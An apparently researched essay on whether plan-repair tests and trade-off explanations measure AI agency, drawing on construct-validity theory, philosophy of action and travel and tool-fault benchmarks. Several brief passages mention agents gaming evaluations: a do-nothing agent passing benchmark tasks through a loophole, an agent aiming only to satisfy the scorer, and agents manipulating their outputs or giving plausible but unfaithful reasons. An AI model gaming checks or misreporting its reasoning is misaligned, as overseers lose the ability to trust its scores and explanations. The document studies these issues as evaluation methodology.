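# Testing AI agency through plan repair and explanation of trade-offs: what such evaluations measure

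## What these tests consist of and what construct validity asks of them

In a plan-repair test, an evaluator gives an AI system a goal, waits until there is a plan for reaching it, and then changes the circumstances so that part of the plan stops working. The score depends on what the system does next. In a longer version of the test, the evaluator finishes by asking for a trade-off explanation, which states what the new plan gains and loses compared with an available alternative and why that exchange was acceptable.

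Such tests interest people who build or buy AI agents, because an agent that books travel or operates software over many steps will meet circumstances its first plan didn't cover. They also interest people who want to know whether an AI system has agency, a word that different authors define quite differently. A system that repairs its plan and explains its choice appears to be pursuing something. Whether the scores support that reading is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support treating a score as a measure of a named attribute.

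### The steps of the test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a machine-learning model integrated with tools, memory and knowledge. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that produces text in reply. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules. A test score depends on both the model and the scaffold, because allowing more retries can raise the score without any change to the model.

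A plan is a time-ordered set of actions for reaching a goal within constraints. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalises what happens when a disruption affects a travel plan. The traveller's request q contains the goal and requirements such as destinations, dates and budget. The environment K contains the facts about flights, hotels and prices. An itinerary is feasible if it satisfies every constraint that q and K impose, and the accepted plan P is feasible. A disruption then removes a resource, which changes K to K′ but leaves q the same. The system can then return a revised itinerary P′, report that no feasible itinerary remains, or fail. P′ counts as a success only if it is feasible under K′, however much of P it preserves. A system's failure to find a feasible itinerary does not show that none exists. The scheme does not cover the request for an explanation,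 which would come after the system's response.

Take a traveller who has accepted a plan of ten bookings and must be at a meeting on Monday at 09:00. The airline cancels the flight. Three revisions are available:

| Revision | Bookings kept | Extra cost | Arrival | In time for the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 180 euros | Monday 08:00 | Yes |
| Y | 4 | 20 euros | Sunday 22:00 | Yes |
| Z | 9 | 10 euros | Monday 11:00 | No |

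Z fails because it gets the traveller to the meeting two hours late. A scorer that checked only bookings and price would still rank it first, because it is the cheapest of the three and keeps as many bookings as X.

X and Y both reach the goal, and which is better depends on what a kept booking is worth. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) uses a stability price, a penalty for each unit of plan distance, which is the number of actions that appear in only one of the old and new plans. X replaces only the flight, a distance of 2. Y drops six bookings and, if it replaces each of them, has a distance of 12. X costs 160 euros more than Y. If arrival time did not matter, X would suit a traveller whose stability price is above 16 euros, and Y would suit one whose price is lower. But arrival time does matter, and Y arrives ten hours earlier. To explain choosing X, an agent would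 therefore have to say that X spends 160 euros and gives up ten hours of slack to save five more bookings, and then give a reason, such as the traveller's request to keep the hotel next to the office.

X looks like the result of plan repair, which revises the broken plan while keeping what still works. Y looks more like the result of replanning, which makes a new plan from the current state without trying to preserve the old one. These terms describe methods, so a replanner could still produce X by chance, but on average the difference is large. Yuan and colleagues compared a replanner with a planning program called IPyHOPPER. In the replanner, an LLM extracts the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver searches for a complete new itinerary. IPyHOPPER divides the trip into tasks and subtasks and redoes the part containing the failed action, widening the repair if that does not work.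 On the 346 trips that both repaired, the replanner changed 6.8 items per trip and kept 65% of the old itinerary, while IPyHOPPER changed one item and kept 93%.

### Two halves with separate origins

The repair part of the test comes from classical planning, a branch of computer science that predates language models. Researchers in that field had already studied how to reuse a plan after its goals or conditions change. The explanation part comes from research on how planners and models explain their choices. Researchers in the two areas have mostly used separate tasks and scoring.

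Recent travel benchmarks show the split. Yuan and colleagues score feasibility, stability and computing cost. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have agents write and revise minute-by-minute itineraries, and use an LLM-based traveller simulator to assess factors such as fatigue. The 18 language models they tested tended to produce itineraries that were technically feasible but exhausting and poorly matched to the traveller's profile. This finding concerns the quality of the plans, and doesn't show whether a model could have stated what it was trading away.

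Two other works come closer to joining the halves. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a procedure that adds a trade-off to an existing planning task by creating a hidden user who would accept a weaker version of one requirement in return for something else, but whose request doesn't mention this. To check that people would accept these trade-offs, the researchers had 20 participants judge six travel cases each. In every case, a majority chose the plan outside the stated request when it offered the real trade-off. When it instead offered a decoy that the traveller did not care about, most stayed with the plan that the request allowed. The sample is small, but the method gives an evaluator something that the itinerary above lacks, a trade-off that people have confirmed is acceptable, independently of any agent's performance.

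A limited search found no benchmark that scores a repaired plan and a trade-off explanation together. The closest match is a set of instructions for an LLM judge in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). For each replan in an agent's record, the judge has to identify what triggered it, decide whether the reason for replanning was justified, copy out the agent's written rationale, and assess whether the new plan is a logical, necessary and efficient correction. An agent could do well on all of these points with the rationale "the flight was cancelled", which is true but mentions no trade-off. For now, the evidence for a combined test has to come from separate studies of plan repair and trade-off explanation, and evidence that supports testing one does not support testing the other.

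### Construct validity

The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what research a test needs before publication, and had difficulty with personality tests. A spelling test can be checked against dictation, but there is no such standard for anxiety or hostility because any rating used for comparison is itself open to doubt. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), set out what to do in such cases.

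They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, a set of laws or rough regularities that tie it to other constructs and, somewhere in the network, to things one can observe. To test an interpretation, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks whether they hold. In one of their illustrations, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But once someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can argue that it measures academic ambition, and further results then count for or against each interpretation. The imagined test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers'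 ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, as one would predict if it measured anxiety but not if it measured ambition.

In their account, "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." If people draw several conclusions from the same score, some may be sound and others not. In the itinerary example, "this system finds feasible revisions after a flight cancellation" and "this system has agency" are two inferences from one score, and each needs its own support.

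Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, brought the various types of validity together under construct validity. In his view, evidence about content, correlations and the consequences of testing all bears on what a score means. He also extended the idea beyond persons, since a score can describe a group, an institution or an object. It is therefore easy to extend to software, and an evaluator can use the method without first deciding whether an AI system has a mind.

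### Kinds of evidence and kinds of fault

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks sample the whole domain that the construct refers to, in proportion to the importance of each part. If every item is a cancelled flight with an obvious replacement, the score does not measure how a system handles a hotel that closes, a meeting that moves to Sunday, or a trip that no revision can save. Yuan and colleagues include 125 trips that cannot be saved among their 500 single disruptions, and a system gets credit for these only by recognising the conflict.

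Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same construct that work by different means. Suppose one test asks systems to repair a trip that loses a flight, and a second asks them to repair a warehouse schedule that loses a lorry. If both measure the ability to repair plans, systems that do well on the first should tend to do well on the second. Agreement with another travel test that used the same booking tools would be weaker support, because the shared tools could explain it.

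Discriminant evidence is the absence of a correlation where the theory expects none, and Messick considers it particularly important for ruling out rival interpretations. Scores for explaining a trade-off, for example, should not simply reflect how fluently a system writes. Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate the minimum effect of such contamination. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Likewise, if the ability to explain trade-offs is defined as independent of fluency, a correlation of .40 between explanation scores and fluency would mean that at least 16% of the reliable variation in those scores has nothing to do with that ability.

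Predictive evidence relates the score to later outcomes outside the test. Systems that score well on the simulated cancellation should get more travellers to their meetings, with fewer lost bookings, when airlines cancel real flights.

For Messick, validity also depends on evidence that test-takers actually use the processes the task is meant to require. A log that shows the system looking up Y and comparing it with X before booking X provides such evidence, but a log that contains only X does not, even if the system's later explanation mentions Y.

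Tests go wrong in two basic ways. One is to leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. A scorer that records only whether the traveller arrives by 09:00 gives X and Y the same mark, so it doesn't measure the ability to preserve a plan. A less obvious example is the design of Yuan and colleagues, who give every system the same finished itinerary. This allows a fair comparison of repair methods, but it also means that no system repairs a plan it made itself, which is a serious omission on some accounts of agency.

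The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the construct affects the score. It can make the task too hard, as when the booking tool returns arrival times in an unlabelled time zone and a system that reasons well about trade-offs picks Z. It can also make the task too easy, as when the prompt lists the three revisions and marks Z as late. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick warns that the point is contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" that American teaching standards had adopted. Similarly, skill in putting a trade-off into words is irrelevant to a measure of plan repair but relevant to a measure of explanation, and testing cannot settle whether it is part of agency.

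### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Researchers have begun to apply these standards to AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the full vocabulary of construct validity to tests of agents. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of practice.

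The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189, an LLM screened those for relevance and kept 522, and 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445. The experts then coded each article with a questionnaire covering the phenomenon the benchmark claimed to measure, the task, the scoring and the conclusions. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only middling, with a mean kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of .524. Small differences between the percentages therefore deserve little weight.

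Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Among those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite. One example in the review is "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising a user's intent, alignment and producing structured output. The review recommends measuring the parts of a composite separately. By that advice, a test that combines plan repair and explanation should report a score for each before adding them together.

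Only 16.0% of the reviewed articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a ranking can easily mislead. In the travel study by Yuan and colleagues, for example, the best replanner succeeded in 485 of 500 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484, and the researchers rightly decline to rank them on that difference. Of the reviewed articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, a comparison needed for convergent evidence.

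The review stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't measure the quality of the newest agent tests. It shows that a benchmark could pass peer review at the leading conferences with a disputed definition and no error bars.

### From a good score to a claim of agency

Concluding that an agent has agency because it repaired a plan and explained the trade-off is justified only if four things are true. First, the scorer must be right that the revision was feasible and that the explanation stated what the revision gained and lost. Second, the success must come from the ability being tested and not from a loophole like the one that let a do-nothing agent pass 38% of the tasks in an airline benchmark that Zhu and colleagues examined. Third, the ability must extend beyond the trips in the test. Fourth, having that ability must amount to agency, or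 at least be a sign of it.

Doubts about each stage of an agent evaluation compound. Caban offers a simple model with three stages: generating the tasks, simulating the user and judging the output. If these preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole evaluation preserves at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and for most evaluations nobody could supply the three figures. Still, the model shows why a well-checked scorer cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

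The last step, from ability to agency, is the hardest, as the results for IPyHOPPER show. Cronbach and Meehl recommend, among other procedures, comparing groups that ought to differ. A scale of attitudes towards the church, for example, should separate churchgoers from people who stay away, and failure to do so would cast serious doubt on the scale. Most people would put IPyHOPPER, a conventional planning program with no language model, in the group without agency. Yet it repairs itineraries about as often as the best LLM-based system in the comparison and preserves far more of them. IPyHOPPER doesn't explain trade-offs, but requiring explanations may not separate the groups either, because a few lines of code could subtract the row for Y from the row for X and print the result as a sentence.

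When a prediction fails in this way, Cronbach and Meehl allow three interpretations. The test may not measure the construct. The theory may be wrong, and simple planners may have some agency. Or the experiment may have been a poor one, for example because tidy databases of flights and hotels suit a conventional planner better than the open-ended situations in which agency would show. Choosing between these interpretations takes more than the result, because the choice depends on what the evaluator meant by agency. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Two readers who differ in this way about agency can draw opposite conclusions from IPyHOPPER's 484 successes without misreading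 the data.

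## Saying what agency is to mean before testing for it

Existing accounts of agency predict different things about what a system should do when its plan fails, for example because an airline cancels a flight. The accounts also serve different purposes, such as designing better agents, anticipating harm or writing regulation. An evaluator has to choose one before running the test, because the choice determines which results would count as evidence.

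### What four accounts predict

*Functional agency* comes closest to describing the test. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adapts the concept from an earlier causal definition and gives three conditions. The system must be able to generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relation changes, adapt its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

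Cancelling a flight changes the relation between an action and its outcome, because taking that flight is no longer a way to get to the meeting. If a system responds with a feasible new plan, that is direct evidence that it can adapt, but only indirect evidence that it has a model of what its actions lead to. It could try every flight on the list until the booking tool accepts one, without representing what any of them would achieve.

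Miehling and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree. An outcome model may contain only associations, or it may cover interventions (what an action would bring about) or counterfactuals (what would have happened if a past action had been different). They place an LLM at association, an autonomous car at intervention and a human at counterfactual, based on judgement rather than measurement. A trade-off explanation can include a counterfactual, such as "Had I booked Y, you would have arrived on Sunday at 22:00 with four of your bookings intact". Getting it right is some evidence of a richer outcome model, although functional agency doesn't require a system to explain anything.

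Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, draw no line between agents and other systems. They list four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
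- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over a long horizon.

They use "goal-directedness" more loosely than some later work, which distinguishes how able a system is from how far it uses its abilities towards a goal.

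Repairing a ten-booking trip without instructions is relevant to every characteristic on the list except directness of impact, which the evaluator controls. A simulated booking affects nothing outside the simulation, and requiring a person to approve each purchase also lowers directness. None of the four characteristics involves explanation. If a person reads the system's explanation before approving a booking, the system counts as less agentic on this account, because its choice affects the world only through that person.

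In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want a concept of agency independent of intelligence and criticise agent benchmarks for mixing the two. They propose three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and decision patterns across tasks. Independent operation is how far the system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first approach fails.

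Goal persistence nearly describes plan repair, but the success rate is a poor measure of it. A persistent system may try nine flights and still fail because it is incompetent, and a capable system may fail because it gives up after the first. To measure persistence, the evaluator would have to score whether the system kept going and changed its approach. When no revision can save the trip, a system that never stops trying is also making a mistake, and a scorer that rewards a system for recognising the conflict is rewarding something other than persistence.

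Preference rigidity takes more than one trip to observe, and a system's explanations could help test for it. Suppose a system chooses X and explains that saving five more bookings was worth 160 euros and ten hours of slack. This implies that each extra booking saved was worth at least 32 euros, or 16 euros per unit of plan distance, because replacing a booking removes one action and adds another. If the system refuses a similar exchange on the next trip and nothing in the request explains why, either its preferences are unstable or one of its explanations was wrong. Boddy and Joseph instead propose training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, because an agent might manipulate its outputs. They add that their approach still needs empirical validation.

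The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention predates all of this work. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), Bratman sees an intention as a commitment to a course of action, whereas a desire is only a preference for some state of affairs. An intention resists reconsideration in the sense that it filters the options, so someone who has formed one does not weigh every possible action again at each moment.

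Unlike the other three accounts, Bratman's separates repair from replanning. The cancellation gives a reason to reconsider the flight but not the hotel. X keeps all nine of the bookings that the cancellation left intact and Y reopens five of them, so X looks more like the conduct of an agent with commitments. The evidence is better when keeping the bookings costs something, as it does here, because otherwise a system might keep them merely because that was cheapest. On this account, an explanation should cite the earlier commitment as a reason. Yuan and colleagues hand every system a finished itinerary, so a system can show that it treats the bookings as settled, but not that it formed the intentions behind them.

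### Why repair looks like evidence

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings only press against it, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or finds another way round. With the lover, James wrote in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

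The comparison explains why the evaluator needs a disruption. A script that makes ten bookings in order looks the same as an agent until the airline cancels the flight. Then the script either stops or reserves a hotel that the traveller can't reach. A system that finds another flight behaves more like Romeo, and its behaviour is easier to predict from the goal than from any fixed sequence of steps.

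Testing for James's "indefinitely" requires more than one repair. A single success shows only two paths to the same end, which a script with one backup flight could also produce.

### Three machines that also adapt

A thermostat keeps the heating on longer when somebody opens a window. A satnav calculates a new route when the driver misses a turn. A classical planner such as IPyHOPPER revises an itinerary after a cancellation. Few people would call any of them an agent in the sense that matters here, so they are useful test cases for the four accounts of agency.

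| Account | Thermostat | Satnav | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional agency | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Four characteristics of increasing agency | Low | Moderate, and higher if it also steers | Depends on what it controls |
| Rigidity, independence and persistence | High on the first two, low on persistence | High on all three | High on all three |
| Intention as commitment | No sign of it | Little sign of it | Behaviour fits it |

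Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it has no outcome model and its response to temperature never changes. They do not discuss a satnav. Their nearest case is the autonomous car, which they say has an interventional outcome model and some ability to adapt to context. A satnav leaves the steering to the driver, but it meets all three conditions because it generates instructions from the car's position, stores how each road affects the arrival time, and changes the route when a road closes. The planner, which works from descriptions of what each action changes, also meets them.

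Chan and colleagues' account implies that connecting the satnav to the steering would increase its agency without improving its rerouting. Two systems with identical repair scores can therefore differ in agency because they are installed differently. Operating without a human is not sufficient for agency either. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency because their actions affect only the product they are making.

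The satnav scores high on all three of Boddy and Joseph's dimensions of agency. It always picks the fastest route, never pauses for the driver's input, and recalculates after every wrong turn. This suggests that the three dimensions aren't sufficient for agency. Boddy and Joseph don't claim that they are, and designed them for LLM-based agents.

Bratman's account separates the satnav from the planner, but perhaps in the wrong way. A satnav that searches for a new route from the car's current position gives the old route no weight, so it adapts without commitment. IPyHOPPER preserved far more of the old itineraries than the LLM-based replanner did, so its behaviour fits commitment better. But that stability comes from the order in which the program searches, and testing it on more itineraries will not settle the philosophical dispute over whether a search order can amount to a commitment.

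One response is to accept the result and say that functional agency comes in degrees, and that a satnav has a little. The claim is then defensible but modest, since a buyer learns only that the system has at least as much agency as a satnav. An LLM-based system can repair far more kinds of plan, but Boddy and Joseph would count this breadth as intelligence rather than agency.

Another response is to add a requirement, such as that the system set its own goals. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency concerns autonomy over means, not ends, and a test that begins by assigning the goal can show only autonomy over means. Some biological accounts go further and require goals that arise from the system's own efforts to stay alive, which no travel assistant would satisfy, however well it repaired its plans.

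Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), argues that judging whether an artificial system is an agent takes evidence about its architecture as well as its behaviour. People over-attribute agency from behaviour alone, and a 1944 experiment found that they attribute it even to moving geometric shapes. Wong thinks that if investigators found no plausible architecture behind a system's behaviour, they would stop calling it an agent even if it had met strict behavioural criteria. This fits the common reaction to IPyHOPPER, whose workings are well understood. But standards for architecture are biased too, because researchers base them on human reasoning or animal nervous systems and may rule out agents built differently.

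### Why an explanation might count

The case for asking for an explanation comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped the modern philosophy of action. On her view, as Wong presents it, a person's action is intentional exactly when she could say why she did it, speaking from her own perspective rather than as an observer of herself. She need not have rehearsed the reason, as long as it is available to her. Her answers follow the structure of her plan. For example, she packed the bag to catch the train, and she is catching the train to be at the meeting. A system that could answer in this way for each booking would give evidence of a structure of means and ends. A successful repair alone might leave that structure in doubt, since a lucky guess can also produce X.

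A trade-off explanation must compare the chosen option with an alternative, which Anscombe's criterion does not require. Somebody who keeps her usual hotel out of loyalty acts intentionally even if she never considered Y. In another respect, a trade-off explanation is less demanding than the criterion, because anyone who has the table of revisions can work out that X costs 160 euros more than Y. If a second program can read the log and write the same explanation, the text is no evidence that the first program had a point of view from which to answer.

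Wong also distinguishes whether a system is an agent from whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. Anyone who asks a system "why did you choose X?" assumes that it is an agent and that it chose X, so a fluent answer can't establish either.

In the account of action that Wong draws from Anscombe, only humans are genuine agents, because only they have the capacity for reason. Many philosophers now consider this a defect in the account. Tyler Burge argues that even some single-celled organisms are agents in a primitive sense, because the whole organism coordinates its behaviour through central capacities instead of leaving it to separate parts. A more familiar example is a dog that runs round a fence to reach a ball but doesn't explain the detour. If animals act for goals without explaining them, a system's failure to explain itself is no evidence against its agency.

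A good explanation may then show accountability or verbal skill rather than agency. Ferreira separates the record that lets others trace a system's behaviour from the elements that make the system an agent. Similarly, a manager can tell a customer why a clerk rebooked her, which makes the firm answerable without showing that the manager made the decision. Verbal skill is a possibility because an LLM has learned from many examples of people justifying their choices, so it can give a plausible reason for choosing X whether or not that reason influenced the choice.

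Accountability is worth testing in its own right when a system spends other people's money. But an evaluator who also counts the system's explanation as evidence of agency has to adopt something like Anscombe's criterion, and accept what it implies about the dog, which can't explain its actions.

### The objection that observers supply the goal

James's argument assumes that an observer can tell which end is fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can determine this objectively. They discuss a measure that rates a system's goal-directedness by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a given goal. The standard example is a mouse moving through a maze towards cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, or it may want to stop another mouse from getting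 there first. In general, a goal with conditions p₁ to pₙ is hard to tell apart from one that adds a condition pₙ₊₁, because behaviour that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one.

The same is true of the itinerary. Choosing X is consistent with each of these goals:

- reach the meeting by 09:00;
- reach the meeting by 09:00 and keep the hotel;
- reach the meeting by 09:00 and keep as many bookings as possible;
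- produce whatever the scoring program accepts.

A related problem arises when all the options serve the goal equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so wandering at random and heading for the hole look the same. If every remaining flight lands before 09:00, a system that picks one at random will reach the meeting as reliably as one that chooses carefully.

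They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, because the networks were simple and the classifiers were given raw weights. The probes that Boddy and Joseph propose would instead read an LLM's activations while it works.

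Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's interpretive model fits a system, rather than an underlying property of the system. They concede that such measures can still be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

Plan repair allows a stronger reply, because the traveller's request supplies a goal and the evaluator can test how well the system's behaviour fits it. The evaluator can also name rival goals in advance and choose disruptions for which they predict different actions. For example, to test whether the system aims to keep the hotel or to keep as many bookings as possible, the evaluator could make it choose between saving only the hotel and saving the other eight bookings. If one goal keeps predicting the system's choices while its rivals fail, that regularity is a fact about the system,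 even though the observer chose the words for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar point about what he calls "real patterns". As Wong explains it, a scientist who could calculate every physical movement but never attributed beliefs or desires would miss generalisations that give simpler predictions.

The reply does not fully answer the objection, because a finite set of trips always leaves finer descriptions untested. An evaluator can defend the claim that the traveller's goal fits a system's choices better than the named rivals do, but the evidence does not establish that the system has that goal in some further sense. Chan and colleagues avoid this further claim with their "acts as if" wording.

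### The case against a single agency score

Ferreira argues that no single scale can rank systems by agency, because systems differ in which parts of agency they have. Ferreira instead proposes an *agency signature* of 21 elements. An assessor scores each element 1 if it is a distinct part of the system, ½ if it is partial or implicit and 0 if it is absent, then averages the scores within each of four groups.

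Ferreira's illustrative ratings differ by form of agency in ways that a single score would not show. On the baseline that all forms of agency share, a game-playing agent that learns by playing against itself gets 50% and a coding agent gets 56%. On the elements specific to autonomous agency, where nobody retains authority over the system's behaviour, the game agent gets 83% and the coding agent 17%. On those specific to delegated agency, where the system acts under somebody's revocable authority, the game agent gets 0% and the coding agent 70%.

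Ferreira's minimum for agency requires standing intent, perception of the situation, appraisal of how much the situation matters, selection within constraints, and revision in response to feedback. A system that lacks any of these five falls short, however well it does on the others. A thermostat, for example, falls short because it lacks appraisal. A repair test mainly measures revision and selection within constraints. It provides little evidence of whether a system would decide for itself that a situation calls for action, because the evaluator has already assigned the task.

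Pooling would also hide disagreements between the accounts. Suppose the system asks the traveller before spending the extra 160 euros. For Boddy and Joseph, a system that habitually asks operates less independently and therefore has less agency. Ferreira says that asking for clarification can be highly agentic, since it may keep the system within what the traveller authorised.

Ferreira recommends evaluating capability, violations and fit with the user's authorisation separately, but also offers a formula for a pooled score. It multiplies C, a weighted average of the elements that a system's form of agency requires, by exp(−βV), where V is the total severity of the system's violations and β sets how heavily they count. With C = 0.80 and V = 0.6, the score is 0.44 if β is 1 and 0.75 if β is 0.1. Ferreira does not fix β or the scale of severity, so two laboratories could give the same record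 very different scores. The paper reports no experiments and lists agreement between assessors as an open problem, so its percentages are illustrations.

### What each half of the test can support

The two halves of the test support different claims under each account, and some parts of every account lie beyond both.

| Meaning of agency | What repair supports | What explanation supports | What neither reaches |
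|---|---|---|---|
| Functional agency | Adaptation when an action no longer has its usual outcome | A richer outcome model, if the stated alternatives are correct | Whether the system can set its own ends |
| Four characteristics of increasing agency | Reaching a goal without instructions, over linked decisions | Nothing directly | Directness of impact outside the test |
| Rigidity, independence and persistence | Persistence, if the scorer looks at changes of approach and not only at success | Stable preferences, if the evaluator compares many trips | Whether the three dimensions are enough for agency |
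| Intention as commitment (Bratman) | Keeping settled parts of a plan when doing so has a cost | Earlier commitments serving as reasons | Whether the system formed the intentions, if the evaluator supplied the plan |
| Intentional action as open to "why?" (Anscombe) | Very little without an answer | That the system can produce a reason | Whether the answer comes from the system's own point of view |
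| Primitive agency (Burge) | Flexible pursuit of a goal | Nothing | Whether the behaviour comes from central capacities of the whole system |
| Agency signature | Revision after feedback, and selection within constraints | A record that others can trace | Whether the system would decide for itself when to act |

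## Choosing the disruption

A cancelled flight is a convenient disruption because the problem is immediately clear to the system and other flights are available. Other disruptions come without an error message, clear up by themselves, or leave no way of reaching the meeting. These test different abilities, so an evaluator who has defined agency must then choose a disruption that would elicit the relevant behaviour.

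It helps to work out beforehand what a bare retry would achieve, that is, repeating the failed call unchanged. A programmer can add one in a few lines, and, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego note in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), some agent frameworks supply retry handlers ready-made. A system that gets past a disruption in this way has not revised its plan. For the ten-booking trip, the main choices look like this:

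| Disruption | Example | What the system has to do | Does a bare retry work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit and temporary | The booking tool replies "try again later" | Try again | Yes |
| Explicit and permanent | The airline cancels the flight | Find another route | No |
| Hidden and temporary | One search lists a flight that lands before it takes off | Notice the error | Only if something prompts the retry |
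| Hidden and permanent | Every search with that tool returns nonsense | Notice, then use another source | No |
| Several at once | The flight and the hotel both fall through | Make repairs that fit together | Only if all the faults are temporary |
| Changed goal | The meeting moves to 14:00 | Drop the old deadline | No, because no call has failed |
| Unsolvable | No remaining flight lands in time | Recognise this and say so | No |
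| Fault after payment | The airline takes the money but the confirmation is lost | Check what happened before acting | It seems to, but it may buy a second ticket |

### Explicit or hidden, temporary or permanent

A fault can be explicit, producing an error message, or hidden, producing a reply in the right format with the wrong content. It can also be temporary or permanent. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these two distinctions to get the four fault types in its June 2026 benchmark, ToolMaze.

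ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools for travel, finance, shopping, office work, smart-home devices and general use. The tools take their answers from fixed tables, so runs are reproducible. To make a task, an LLM arranged some of the tools in a graph showing which tools need the output of others. The researchers then listed every valid route through the graph before an LLM wrote a request in ordinary language. Another LLM tried to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if the two graphs matched.

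This produced 400 tasks, 100 for each of four graph structures:

| Structure | Alternatives available | Average number of calls | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 5.30 | 1 |
| Single substitution | A substitute for one step | 5.75 | 2 |
| Multi-path | One sequence of tools in place of another | 6.66 | 2 |
| Combined | Several such choices in one task | 11.00 | 6 |

Each task has one version without faults and one for each fault type, which makes 2,000 instances. The researchers set the faulty step and the false reply in advance, so every system receives the same false reply. Where a step has alternative tools, the fault affects whichever one the system calls first and leaves the others working, so no system can avoid the fault by luck.

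The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the system responded properly to the fault, counting only runs where it encountered the fault. It can respond properly to a temporary fault by retrying or taking another valid route. If no valid route remains, it should stop and report the problem. A run can count as a recovery even if the system fails to complete the rest of the task.

The recovery cost measures wasted effort. Let c be the number of tool calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run, and c* the smallest number that would have sufficed. The recovery cost is 1 − c*/max(c, c*) for a successful run and 1 for a failed run. For example, a system that succeeds in eight calls when four would have sufficed has a recovery cost of 0.5.

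The published average of this cost is flawed because it divides by all runs and counts a cost of zero for those that never met the fault. If a system meets the fault in 60 of 100 runs, and its average cost in those 60 is 0.5, its reported cost is 0.3. A system therefore looks more efficient if it breaks down before the fault arrives. Evaluators who use this measure should average only over the runs that met the fault, as the recovery rate already does.

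In June 2026 the researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt warned of possible faults, the average recovery rates were as follows (the figures for hidden faults come from subtracting the published gaps):

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Hidden | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Hiding the fault lowered recovery by 53.75 percentage points for temporary faults and 20.54 for permanent ones, an average of about 37. The researchers attribute the smaller drop for permanent faults to a floor effect, since a recovery rate of 38.1% has less room to fall.

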